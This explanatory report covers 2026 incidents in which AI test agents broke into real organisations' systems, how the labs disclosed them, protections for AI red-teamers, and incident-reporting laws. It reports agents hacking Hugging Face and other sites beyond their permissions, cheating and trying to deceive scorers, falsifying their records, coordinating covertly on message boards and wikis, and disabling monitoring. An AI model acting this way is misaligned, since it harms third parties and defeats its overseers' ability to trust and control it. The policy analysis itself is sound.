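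UK AISI noticed the activity on July 28 and contained it within about an hour, but did not tell OpenAI until August 3, according to OpenAI (2026). Both organizations had published accounts by August 4. UK AISI acknowledged that it had not told the agents what they could and could not do online. It was more open about this incident than it had been in 2025 about the flaws it found in the companies' products.

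### One testing problem, four announcements

Irregular is a startup that tests models for leading AI companies before release. In some of its tests, a model has to break into a fictional company's simulated network and retrieve hidden information. In the spring of 2026, some of these simulations had internet access they were not supposed to have, and models from four companies broke into the systems of real organizations. In one scenario, the fictional company's name matched a real internet domain. The earliest incident involving an Anthropic model happened in April, and the three involving Google models happened in May.

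Nobody noticed the problem for two months or more. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that it occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Monitoring software was of limited use because it also flags the attacks that a hacking test is meant to produce. Irregular usually had to deliver results within 48 to 72 hours, which can't have left its staff much time to read the records.

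Anthropic found the problem only after OpenAI announced on July 21 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and data. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic started checking its own tests two days later. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and by July 24 had found break-ins at three organizations. On July 27 it told Irregular and contacted the organizations. The two it reached had not noticed anything.

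Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 and says all the relevant companies had heard by late July. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, counts Anthropic among the companies Irregular told, but Anthropic says it warned Irregular.

The four companies then publicly acknowledged their cases separately. Meta confirmed its case after the news site The Information reported it. Willison writes that Google chose not to disclose its three break-ins until The Wall Street Journal approached it.

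| Company | Told the public | What prompted it | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 30 | Its own review | A misunderstanding with Irregular left the tests connected to the internet |
| OpenAI | August 4 | Notice from Irregular | A misconfigured test, with a target named like a real domain |
| Meta | August 5 | A news report | A misconfiguration by Irregular |
| Google | September 18 | A newspaper's inquiry | No harm done, and the model stopped once it recognized a real company |

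The explanations give the same cause but differ on who was to blame. Meta said Irregular had made the mistake, while Anthropic said it would plan its repairs as if it were responsible. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, cites an unnamed source who said Irregular and the AI companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, which suggests they shared the blame.

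Irregular describes all the disclosures as one issue that came from a single test scenario. That fits the case of the matching name, but Anthropic's three incidents involved three different scenarios. Constantin argues that the breaches should be read as a failure to manage a supplier, not as four companies losing control of four models. This reasonably explains how the models got online, and Irregular could close the internet connection. But it does not explain why one Anthropic model continued its attack after recognizing that the target was real, and only Anthropic could change the model.

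Google's silence is the hardest to judge. Its head of security engineering, Heather Adkins, said her team had contacted the affected companies and worked with Irregular on changes to the tests. Other AI companies already knew about the problem from Anthropic's post. Google could therefore argue that everyone who needed to act had been able to. But its silence gave the public a false picture of its models. In early August, when Google already knew of three cases, Willison joked that it needed to catch up with its competitors in accidental hacking.

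Fiat Chrysler also kept an invited finding to itself. A tester it had hired found the Jeep's open port in January 2014, and the public learned of the test only from the recall filing eighteen months later. Google's silence was shorter, and it was less dangerous because Irregular had fixed its tests, while the older Jeeps stayed open to attack. Both companies had decided that the finding did not need an announcement, and they reversed that decision only under outside pressure. Nobody outside the companies knows how many other invited findings have stayed private.

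A testing firm is poorly placed to disclose findings that AI companies have not made public, because those companies are its customers. Irregular said it timed its own account to follow public comments from all the relevant customers, out of respect for their processes. Under that policy, one slow customer can delay the firm's account.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running its own tests when its agents broke into Hugging Face, so Irregular was not involved. The table draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report the company published with it.

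| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | An alert leads staff to a hacking test, but they let it continue |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff take the affected software offline |
| July 6 | OpenAI reports a flaw in that software to its maker, JFrog |
| July 7 | The tests resume |
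| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a break-in |
| July 19 | An alert at OpenAI starts a wider investigation |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the break-in to its agents and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |
| August 26 | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next. Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the attack. But OpenAI's own staff had seen warning signs for almost two months. They handled the software flaw, a familiar kind of problem, well, and reported it to JFrog the day after they investigated the outage. Agents meant to work separately were also cooperating, which was unfamiliar, and OpenAI said the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not understand its significance. The company acknowledged that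 some early signs could have led it to respond sooner.

GM's engineers had made a similar mistake in 2010, when they relied on how their brake controller was supposed to work. OpenAI's own employees were the first to see the odd behavior, but their observation did not reach the right managers. An outside report about the same behavior might not have reached them either.

OpenAI's first announcement left many questions unanswered. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that AI executives were demanding details, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was still under way. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, met OpenAI's executives and called for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He also asked for $100 million in computing power to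 build defenses.

On July 28 and 29, OpenAI (2026) updated its announcement to disclose that agents had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other services, and that the research groups METR and Redwood Research would examine the agents' behavior. In the original announcement, OpenAI had promised more details once the investigation was complete. On July 24, Fortune reported a new statement in which OpenAI promised a technical report. That statement followed the executives' demands, so public pressure may have influenced how much the company revealed.

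### METR's investigation

Two METR employees and one Redwood employee produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more data. They received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. No car researcher in the earlier cases had comparable access to a manufacturer's records.

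About 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks. They had worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating but wrongly believed that the scoring program would check their method. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal answers.

That conclusion changed the public account. On July 21, OpenAI had said the models broke in to obtain test solutions. Hiding the answers better might prevent a repeat if agents broke in only to get them, but it would not stop agents that already have the answers and are trying to deceive the scorer. The investigators also found that about 7% of the records they evaluated had parts falsified by agents, though only on a small scale. A company that investigates its own agents therefore cannot simply trust their records.

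OpenAI set limits on the work. The investigators concentrated on July 7 to 13 and did not examine the earlier incidents during training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or how the company investigated and planned its repairs. They could therefore describe what the agents did, but not judge whether OpenAI should have stopped them in June. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

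METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. It used them to run AI agents that read most of the records, and warned that such agents are often unreliable. It also admitted that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. Any investigation that depends on an invitation has this weakness. But METR published findings that embarrassed its host, while the testers in the 2025 accounts had left the publication of such findings to the companies.

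OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". It locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed some training, and promised stricter isolation of its tests, more monitoring of agents' reasoning and more centralized incident response. METR's investigation did not cover these plans, so outsiders have scrutinized OpenAI's account of its repairs less than its account of the attack.

Uninvited researchers soon found more. In September, Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues reported that OpenAI agents had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis. Three of the four then reported a May attack on RubyGems, a library of software packages. Willison notes that OpenAI had not disclosed it. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, checked its sites and found unauthorized edits and heavy traffic from OpenAI agents. OpenAI had said in July that it knew of nothing else as severe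 as the Hugging Face attack. That may still be true, but the public learned of these cases from people who had agreed to no restrictions on what they could examine or publish.

In an October announcement, Anthropic described other activity by its agents without naming the websites involved. According to a New York Times report that Willison quotes, two people with knowledge of the incidents said the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department site.

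### California's lawsuit

In August, 15 states demanded more openness from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company. He said OpenAI's poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable", Huo (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

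Bonta accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices, of obstructing his investigation, and of being a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the public. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that, according to Bonta, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

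OpenAI replied that it had published detailed reports, notified the affected organizations and cooperated with Bonta's office. It complained that Bonta was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab had found. The Irregular incidents support that complaint, since four companies' models had broken into real systems, but they are not evidence against the charge that OpenAI withheld information from an investigator. No court has ruled on that charge, and outsiders cannot judge it without seeing the full list of incidents.

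Bonta is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. The court could count violations in different ways, but if it treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, OpenAI would owe $200,000, a trivial amount for a company of its size. The other demands are more serious. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI operates and make it give up any profits from the practices he objects to.

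Bonta's suit could make companies more reluctant to publish what they find. He cites OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including an October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A company's lawyers might decide it is safer to write less down and invite fewer investigators. But Bonta is also suing over what OpenAI allegedly withheld, so if he wins on that claim, keeping findings private will carry a legal risk too.

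## Protection for AI testers and legal duties on AI companies

The researchers who found OpenAI's agents on public wikis did not need the company's permission, because the evidence was on other organizations' websites. But testing a hosted model directly requires an account, which the company can close. American law protects these testers less than it protects car researchers, and a 2024 attempt to get AI testers a copyright exemption failed. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require AI companies to report serious incidents. Of the three, only the EU can make a company change or withdraw a model.

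### How a company can shut out a tester

An AI company's usage policy forbids requests for harmful material, such as instructions for making a weapon. Its terms of service let it close the accounts of people who break the policy, or sue them. But a safety tester has to make such requests to learn whether the model refuses them.

In early 2024 Longpre and colleagues reviewed the rules of Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and OpenAI. They knew that Anthropic, Inflection, Midjourney and OpenAI had suspended researchers, Midjourney most often. They found an appeals process at only three of the seven. Most of the suspended researchers stayed anonymous, but the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the review, did not. After he reported that Midjourney's image generator had a plagiarism problem, the company banned him repeatedly and kept his subscription fees.

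A banned researcher can lose much more than the fees, because many researchers use the same account for their other work. Longpre and colleagues thought this gave researchers a reason to study milder attacks, or to share serious findings only with people they knew. Their evidence came from conversations among themselves and with colleagues. They acknowledged that it left out anyone who had avoided the work altogether. The same gap makes it hard to judge how much car research copyright law prevented.

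Many testers used Meta's open-weight Llama models, which they could attack on their own computers. This is the nearest thing in AI to buying a car and taking it apart. But testers learn little this way about the filters that a company runs on its own servers.

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue good-faith researchers who followed its disclosure rules. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved "sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith, which made their existing promises less useful. Under a technical safe harbor, a company would not close such researchers' accounts. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse, or the company could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension.

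The second promise is harder to keep because a researcher and a criminal may send a model the same text. Advance approval partly solves this, but it favors researchers backed by an institution. Anyone can appeal, but by then the research has already stopped.

OpenAI extended its legal safe harbor to research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, though Longpre and colleagues found the safe harbor's scope ambiguous. In July 2023, many leading companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, but Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported in February 2025 that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

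OpenAI has since opened its safety bounty to the public, and Anthropic takes jailbreak reports by email. These channels give some testers a recognized way to report problems, but a researcher who studies racial bias in chatbots gains little from a program that pays for biological jailbreaks.

### The 2024 request for a copyright exemption

After car researchers won an exemption from section 1201, the copyright law's ban on breaking digital locks, AI researchers sought one too. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) records that Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative AI models. HackerOne, the firm OpenPolicy and the Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies for legal protection of security research, asked the office to extend the proposed exemption to research on other harmful outputs. A group of academics that included Longpre supported them,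 arguing that the existing exemption for security research might not cover tests for discrimination and other problems that are not security flaws.

The Justice Department's computer-crime section wrote to the Copyright Office in April 2024, stressing the value of research into the safety and trustworthiness of AI. Law360's *Clarify DMCA Carveout For AI Research, DOJ Says* described the department as showing "some support" for the proposed exemption. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises on exemptions, favored an exemption.

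An association of app makers opposed the request, as did groups representing copyright owners and the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They objected that the exemption could reach any device containing AI, even a disc player. They also argued that contracts were stopping the researchers, not digital locks. The Register of Copyrights accepted the second argument after considering each of the barriers that researchers had described:

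- **Accounts.** A banned researcher may open a new account with a different credit card and phone number. Most of the district courts that have considered the question have held that using a valid password does not break a lock, even if the user has no right to it. Hacking the login system could break one, but nobody had proposed that.
- **Rate limits.** Companies restrict how quickly a user can send requests. Researchers who program their software to wait between requests are staying within the limit. The Register also doubted that switching internet addresses to avoid the limit would count as breaking a lock.
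- **Safeguards.** A lock, in the law's sense, requires a key or some similar step before it gives access. A chatbot's filters let through a nearly infinite variety of requests without one. The model processes a jailbreak in the same way as any other text.

The last point separates chatbots from the locked car computers in the earlier dispute, because a chatbot responds to anyone who types a question.

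The Register also found little evidence that section 1201 had stopped any AI research. One team limited its jailbreak tests of Ernie, a chatbot made by the Chinese company Baidu, because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated attempts. The team did not mention copyright law. Southen finished his project by opening two more accounts, and there was no sign that Midjourney had threatened him under section 1201.

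The supporters replied that fear was an effect of the law. Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Letter* (2024) cited an open letter in which more than 350 AI researchers and professionals described legal risks as a deterrent. The *Ex Parte Letter* also argued that the Copyright Office had not required lawsuits or threats as proof for related exemptions. The Register agreed that such proof was not always necessary, but she gave weight to its absence because she doubted a company could win a section 1201 claim over this kind of research.

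She argues persuasively that an exemption would not have reopened any accounts. She also worried that granting one would imply that similar research without an exemption was illegal. Still, a researcher without a lawyer may give up after receiving a legal threat that would fail in court, and an exemption would have made such threats easier to dismiss.

NTIA accepted most of the Register's analysis but disagreed about jailbreaks that extract a system prompt, the hidden instructions that companies often give a model and train it not to reveal. NTIA thought that extracting those instructions would break a digital lock, so researchers did need protection. It also asked the Register to read the existing security exemption as covering some AI research. She declined, partly because that exemption requires a lawfully acquired device or the permission of the system's owner, and a researcher testing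 a hosted model against the company's wishes has neither.

The Register had broader doubts about allowing tests on other people's servers, because such tests could impose computing costs on the company and invite abuse. Testing a car in a garage avoids these problems, but they arise when the flaw is on a carmaker's server.

The U.S. Copyright Office announced in *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) that the Librarian of Congress had adopted the Register's recommendations in full. Suzy Wilson, the office's general counsel, said the refusal was "not a statement by us regarding the underlying policy", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Register suggested that Congress might want to act and invited researchers to return with evidence that section 1201 was affecting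 their work.

Some supporters found good news in the refusal. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* pointed out that a researcher threatened under section 1201 could now quote the office's reasoning in reply. Casey Ellis of Bugcrowd also welcomed it, according to Alger's (2024) *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA*. But the office was describing particular techniques, and a court could adopt NTIA's view of system prompts instead. The refusal also did not affect other anti-hacking laws.

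The Justice Department's 2022 policy against charging good-faith researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to security research, so testing an AI system for bias may not qualify. According to Federal News Network's *DoJ revising vulnerability disclosure framework to encourage AI red teaming*, the department wants its revised framework to encourage independent research on safety as well as security. The revision would clarify the government's position, but AI companies would still write their own terms of service.

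### The current round of exemptions

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets out the next opportunity to seek exemptions. Petitions were due on August 24, 2026. On October 28, the Register said she intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which had drawn serious opposition. Car researchers can expect to keep their protection until October 2030.

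The office grouped the requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes. Its overview of the round does not list all ten, so AI testing may or may not be among them. Supporters of each class have until December 7 to file evidence, and opponents have until February 22, 2027.

A new AI request would need better evidence than the last one. The most useful evidence would be a letter from an AI company threatening a tester under section 1201, or a project that researchers abandoned on a lawyer's advice about that law. More examples of closed accounts would probably fail for the same reason as last time.

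### HackerOne's standard promise

On January 20, 2026, HackerOne, which had supported the exemption, offered companies a private substitute for it. According to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026), companies that adopt it promise to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, refrain from legal action, and grant limited exceptions to restrictive terms of service. They also promise to support researchers if someone else sues them over authorized work.

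HackerOne had offered a similar promise for ordinary security research since 2022. It wrote a separate one for AI because AI testing often involves methods and results that do not fit the older rules, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. A jailbreak, for example, may involve only a conversation that the company's terms forbid, without unauthorized access to a computer.

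The promise covers much of the legal half of Longpre's proposal but is less clear about account bans. An exception to the terms removes the usual reason for a ban, but an automated system may still suspend the tester, and the announced commitments don't include a way to appeal. The promise also applies only to AI systems that the company making it owns or controls. A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model can authorize tests of its own product, but it can't stop the model's developer from objecting.

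Any HackerOne customer can adopt the promise, including Anthropic, which runs its public bounty there. Neither SiliconANGLE nor Help Net Security named a company that had adopted it, and no leading AI developer is publicly known to have done so. HackerOne sells bounty programs and benefits if companies invite more testing, so its enthusiasm is not evidence that companies want the promise.

### A policy written by the testers

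Companies wrote most of the rules for disclosure in the car cases, and GM's rules let it postpone publication indefinitely. Some AI evaluators have begun to write their own disclosure rules. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, which sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations of AI, requires evaluators to publish and follow a policy for disclosing the vulnerabilities they find.

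The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and investigates incidents, is dated August 27, 2026 and is intended to meet that requirement. The policy separates security vulnerabilities from behavioral flaws. A problem counts as a security vulnerability if people widely agree that it is undesirable, attackers could soon use it to cause real harm, and a specific, feasible fix exists. Transluce generally tells the developer about these vulnerabilities first and publishes within 60 days. It will wait longer only if both sides agree and the developer is making a genuine effort to fix the problem.

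That is shorter than the 90 days makers got after the 2025 Pwn2Own contest. It suits hosted models, but it would give a carmaker waiting on a supplier very little time.

Transluce counts universal jailbreaks and the most severe biological and cyber weaknesses as security vulnerabilities, whereas the main public bounties exclude jailbreaks. But Transluce's definition also requires a specific, feasible fix, which companies say many jailbreaks lack. A developer would gain nothing by arguing that a jailbreak with no known fix does not qualify for advance notice, because Transluce would then be freer to publish immediately.

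Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing behavioral flaws such as flattery, deception, hate speech and harmful responses to people in mental distress. It considers whether the developer is likely to fix the flaw in the time available, and whether secrecy would protect the public. A jailbreak that yields weapons advice is more dangerous once many people know about it. But publicity about a chatbot that encourages delusions helps its users choose a safer product and is of little use to criminals.

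The policy also gives companies a reason to treat researchers well. Transluce may withhold advance notice from a developer that has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor, or that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. Such a company could learn of a serious flaw only when the public does. This could expose its users before a fix exists, so Transluce would have to decide whether putting pressure on the company justifies that risk. Transluce can still leave details that would help attackers out of what it publishes.

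Transluce's power is limited. It is one organization, and a company may worry more about the hundreds of researchers who have made no such threat. Confidentiality agreements also override its policy when Transluce tests a system with special access. Transluce promises to follow the spirit of its rules there, but the company would have a say over publication, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their invited testers.

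### What companies must report

None of these private rules obliges a company to tell a government anything. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, does. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it defines a critical safety incident as one of these events:

- Someone tampers with or steals a model's parameters, or gains unauthorized access to them, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
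- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law reserves this term for risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

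A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

Most external findings fall outside this list. A university's report of a universal jailbreak is not an incident unless harm has followed. Even the break-in at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, would probably count only under the last heading, and lawyers could dispute whether it qualified. The threshold of 10^26 operations could also exempt a capable model trained with less computation.

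Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the same office, which gives outsiders an alternative if a company ignores them. But the law does not require the company to answer them or repair the flaw, and it exempts incident reports from public-records requests. A law of this kind would have allowed Google's silence about its models' break-ins, since a company can report to the state without telling the public.

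SB 53 affects outside findings less directly. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a company promised in its framework to investigate outside reports within a set time, ignoring one could violate the law. The law does not require companies to make that promise.

New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened. It also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

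The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets deadlines for the first report. Developers that follow the code report within two days of learning of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm.

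| Law | First report due | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

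The American penalties are small for companies of this size, and each is far below Fiat Chrysler's 2015 penalty for mishandling recalls. A fine of 3% of turnover is large enough to concern a company's directors, though the Commission can impose less.

The EU code also addresses external findings more directly than either state law. Companies that sign it promise to give some independent evaluators free access to their models after release. They also promise not to retaliate against those evaluators, legally or technically, if the evaluators follow certain rules. A company generally cannot delay publication of a finding for more than 30 business days after learning of it, unless publishing would materially increase the risk. These terms combine Longpre's two safe harbors with a disclosure deadline. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, while Meta refused. The promise not to retaliate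 covers evaluators whom a company has accepted, so an uninvited tester with an ordinary account may get no protection.

### Who can order a change

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict access to a model, or withdraw or recall it. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, so outside researchers who persuade the panel may be able to prompt an official investigation. Withdrawal would work well for a hosted model, but not for an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

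Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives officials a comparable power, and no US agency can order a general recall of AI models as NHTSA can with cars. Governments have used other laws instead. Export controls preceded Anthropic's new safeguards for Fable 5, and California is asking a judge to order changes at OpenAI. Both are less predictable than a recall law because neither specifies in advance which flaws a company must fix.

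Members of Congress have proposed several laws to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law as of early December 2026. One of the older bills, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make developers submit advanced systems to a Department of Energy testing program before release. This requirement is closer to Europe's approval of new car models before sale than to an American recall. Developers that violated it would pay at least $1 million a day.

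Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced another bill that month, the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue an AI developer for harm caused by a defective design or a failure to warn. A lawsuit under the act could force a company to explain what it did with an earlier outside report. The act would be of little use before anyone had suffered harm, which was also the weakness of the Jeep owners' case. Both bills will lapse if this Congress doesn't pass them before it ends in January 2027.

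## Which conditions made carmakers act, and whether AI labs face them

Carmakers that could deliver a fix cheaply usually did so within weeks, even when nobody had announced a deadline. Deadlines and regulators seem to have mattered most when the fix was expensive or the company was reluctant. An AI company can change a model on its own servers faster than most carmakers can change a car. But it may disagree with whoever reports a flaw about what is broken, and may be unable to fix the flaw completely.

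### Twelve cases compared

The table measures time from an outsider's report, so the Jeep's starts in October 2014, nine months after a hired tester found the open port. "Later" means a condition held only once a fix was available, and a question mark means the public record does not settle whether it held. The authority column shows whether an official body could have ordered a fix, even if it never did. The table omits the break-ins by AI companies' own agents because they did not begin with an outsider's report of a flaw.

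| Case | Time to a fix | Public demonstration | Deadline | Authority | Delivery route | Legal protection | Staffed channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM Impala, 2010 | Nearly 5 years | Make unnamed | No | Yes | Not ready | No | No |
| Immobilizer chip, 2012 | None known for older cars | No | Blocked in court | ? | None | No | ? |
| Jeep, 2014 | 9 months | Later | Yes | Yes | Slow | No | ? |
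| BMW, 2014 | About a year at most | No | ? | ? | Fast | ? | ? |
| GM OwnStar, 2015 | Days | Yes | Yes | ? | Fast | No | Partly |
| Tesla Model S, 2016 | 10 days | Later | None known | Yes | Fast | ? | Yes |
| Alpine radio, 2024 | Refused | Partly | Yes | ? | ? | ? | Yes |
| PerfektBlue, 2024 | 4 months at the supplier, over a year at some carmakers | No | None known | Partly | Slow | ? | Yes |
| Kia, 2024 | 9 weeks | No | None stated | No | Fast | No | Partly |
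| Subaru, 2024 | 16 hours | No | None stated | No | Fast | No | Yes |
| Ben-Gurion jailbreak, 2025 | None known | No | ? | No | Fast | Partly | Partly |
| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | 1 business day | No | None known | No | Fast | Yes | Yes |

Every company that fixed its flaw within ten days did so through its servers or a remote update. Where companies had no fast way to deliver a fix, every fix took at least four months. But being able to deliver a fix quickly does not guarantee a quick fix. Kia took nine weeks to change its own website, and no AI company is known to have fixed the Ben-Gurion jailbreak, although the companies could have changed their hosted models at any time. The delivery method may also not explain all of the speed, because a company that has built remote updates, as Tesla had, probably also employs engineers who can write a fix.

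The record on deadlines is mixed. Tesla, Subaru and OpenAI acted quickly without a stated deadline, while Alpine refused to act despite one and Volkswagen went to court. A deadline seems to have made the most difference with the Jeep, but that is a single case.

A public demonstration did little when viewers could not tell which company had made the hacked car. According to WIRED, the Impala researchers took over the car again, with its logos taped over, for the PBS program *Nova* in 2012, and GM's cars stayed vulnerable for two more years. Charlie Miller told the magazine that he and Chris Valasek staged a "big to-do" with the Jeep because the academics' work had not had the impact they wanted. Their demonstration became public only after Fiat Chrysler had released its update, so it can help explain the recall but not the update.

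Regulatory power did not guarantee a quick fix, since NHTSA could have ordered a recall of the Impala in 2010 and did not. Nor was it necessary, since Subaru acted overnight with no recall in prospect. The Jeep recall is the best evidence that an authority can get more from a reluctant company. Anthropic added new safeguards to its Fable 5 model after US export controls, which suggests the same about AI companies. The table omits that case because the time from report to fix is not public.

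Staffed reporting channels helped at Tesla and OpenAI, and Kia lost almost three days because the finders did not know where to send their report. But Alpine had a working channel and still declined to act. The immobilizer case shows that legal protection for researchers can matter, though the table can't show how much research its absence prevented.

Twelve cases are too few to separate these causes, because six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways. Many cells in the table are also uncertain. Unpublished cases are missing, and including them could make companies look better or worse.

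Comparing cases from before and after 2015 doesn't solve the problem, because too much changed at once. Within about two years, the Jeep hack made headlines, GM and BMW repaired cars remotely, carmakers opened reporting programs, and American researchers won a copyright exemption. Carmakers had also learned that such attacks were possible, which isn't among the six conditions. Stefan Savage told WIRED in 2015 that protecting cars had become a matter of "resources and will. But not ignorance." AI companies have known from the start that their systems could be attacked, so they would have little excuse for being surprised, as GM was in 2010.

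### Evidence from ordinary software

Studies of ordinary software cover far more flaws. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that tracked security flaws, to test whether software makers released patches sooner once a flaw was public. They found that disclosure raised the chance of a patch arriving at any given moment by 137%, and that publishing a flaw immediately brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

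The same study found that companies responded faster to flaws that CERT/CC had handled. Arora and colleagues suggest that CERT/CC had better lines of communication with the companies and gave them useful analysis. This is some evidence that a trusted channel matters as well as publicity, though CERT/CC may have handled flaws that companies would have taken seriously anyway.

The main difficulty is that people do not choose at random which flaws to publish. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalyzed data for 2001 to 2003 that Arora's team had released. In the raw figures, public flaws stayed unpatched longer than private ones. The post attributes this to finders tending to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and companies fixing those first. After adjusting for severity, year and type of company, it concluded that patches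 for privately reported flaws took about 35% longer. The difference was around 90% for minor flaws but only 13% for severe ones, so publicity seemed to help least with the flaws that most needed fast patches. In a revised model, the average difference was 63%.

That conclusion may be backwards. The post used a Cox model, which estimates how likely a patch is to arrive at each moment, so a positive coefficient normally means a faster patch. The coefficients for open-source software and severe flaws are positive, as one would expect, but so is the average effect of private reporting. Unless that variable is mislabeled, the model implies that companies fixed privately reported flaws faster on average, with the advantage disappearing by 2003. The model also explains little of the variation in patch times. The reanalysis shows how much the answer depends on how researchers adjust for severity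 and year, but it does not refute Arora's result.

Arora's team studied publication, whereas a disclosure deadline is a threat to publish. *Are Vulnerability Disclosure Deadlines Justified?* (McQueen, Wright and Wellman, 2011) tested the effect of that threat. In August 2010 the Zero Day Initiative, which later ran the car-hacking contests, announced that it would give software makers six months to fix a flaw before disclosing it. The researchers compared flaws the initiative had reported the previous winter with those it reported in the 87 days after the announcement.

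| | Before the deadline policy | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 56 | 81 |
| Took more than six months | 51.8% | 25.9% |
| Announced without a patch | 1 | 12 |
| Average time to announcement | 189 days | 122 days |

A drop this large in slow cases would happen by chance only about once in a thousand tries. The average fell partly because the measured time ended when a flaw was published at the deadline, even if it still had no patch. Google and the security firm Rapid7 also announced deadlines in 2010, so the software industry may have been speeding up anyway. A drawback of the policy was that users learned of 12 flaws, about 15% of the total, before they could install a patch.

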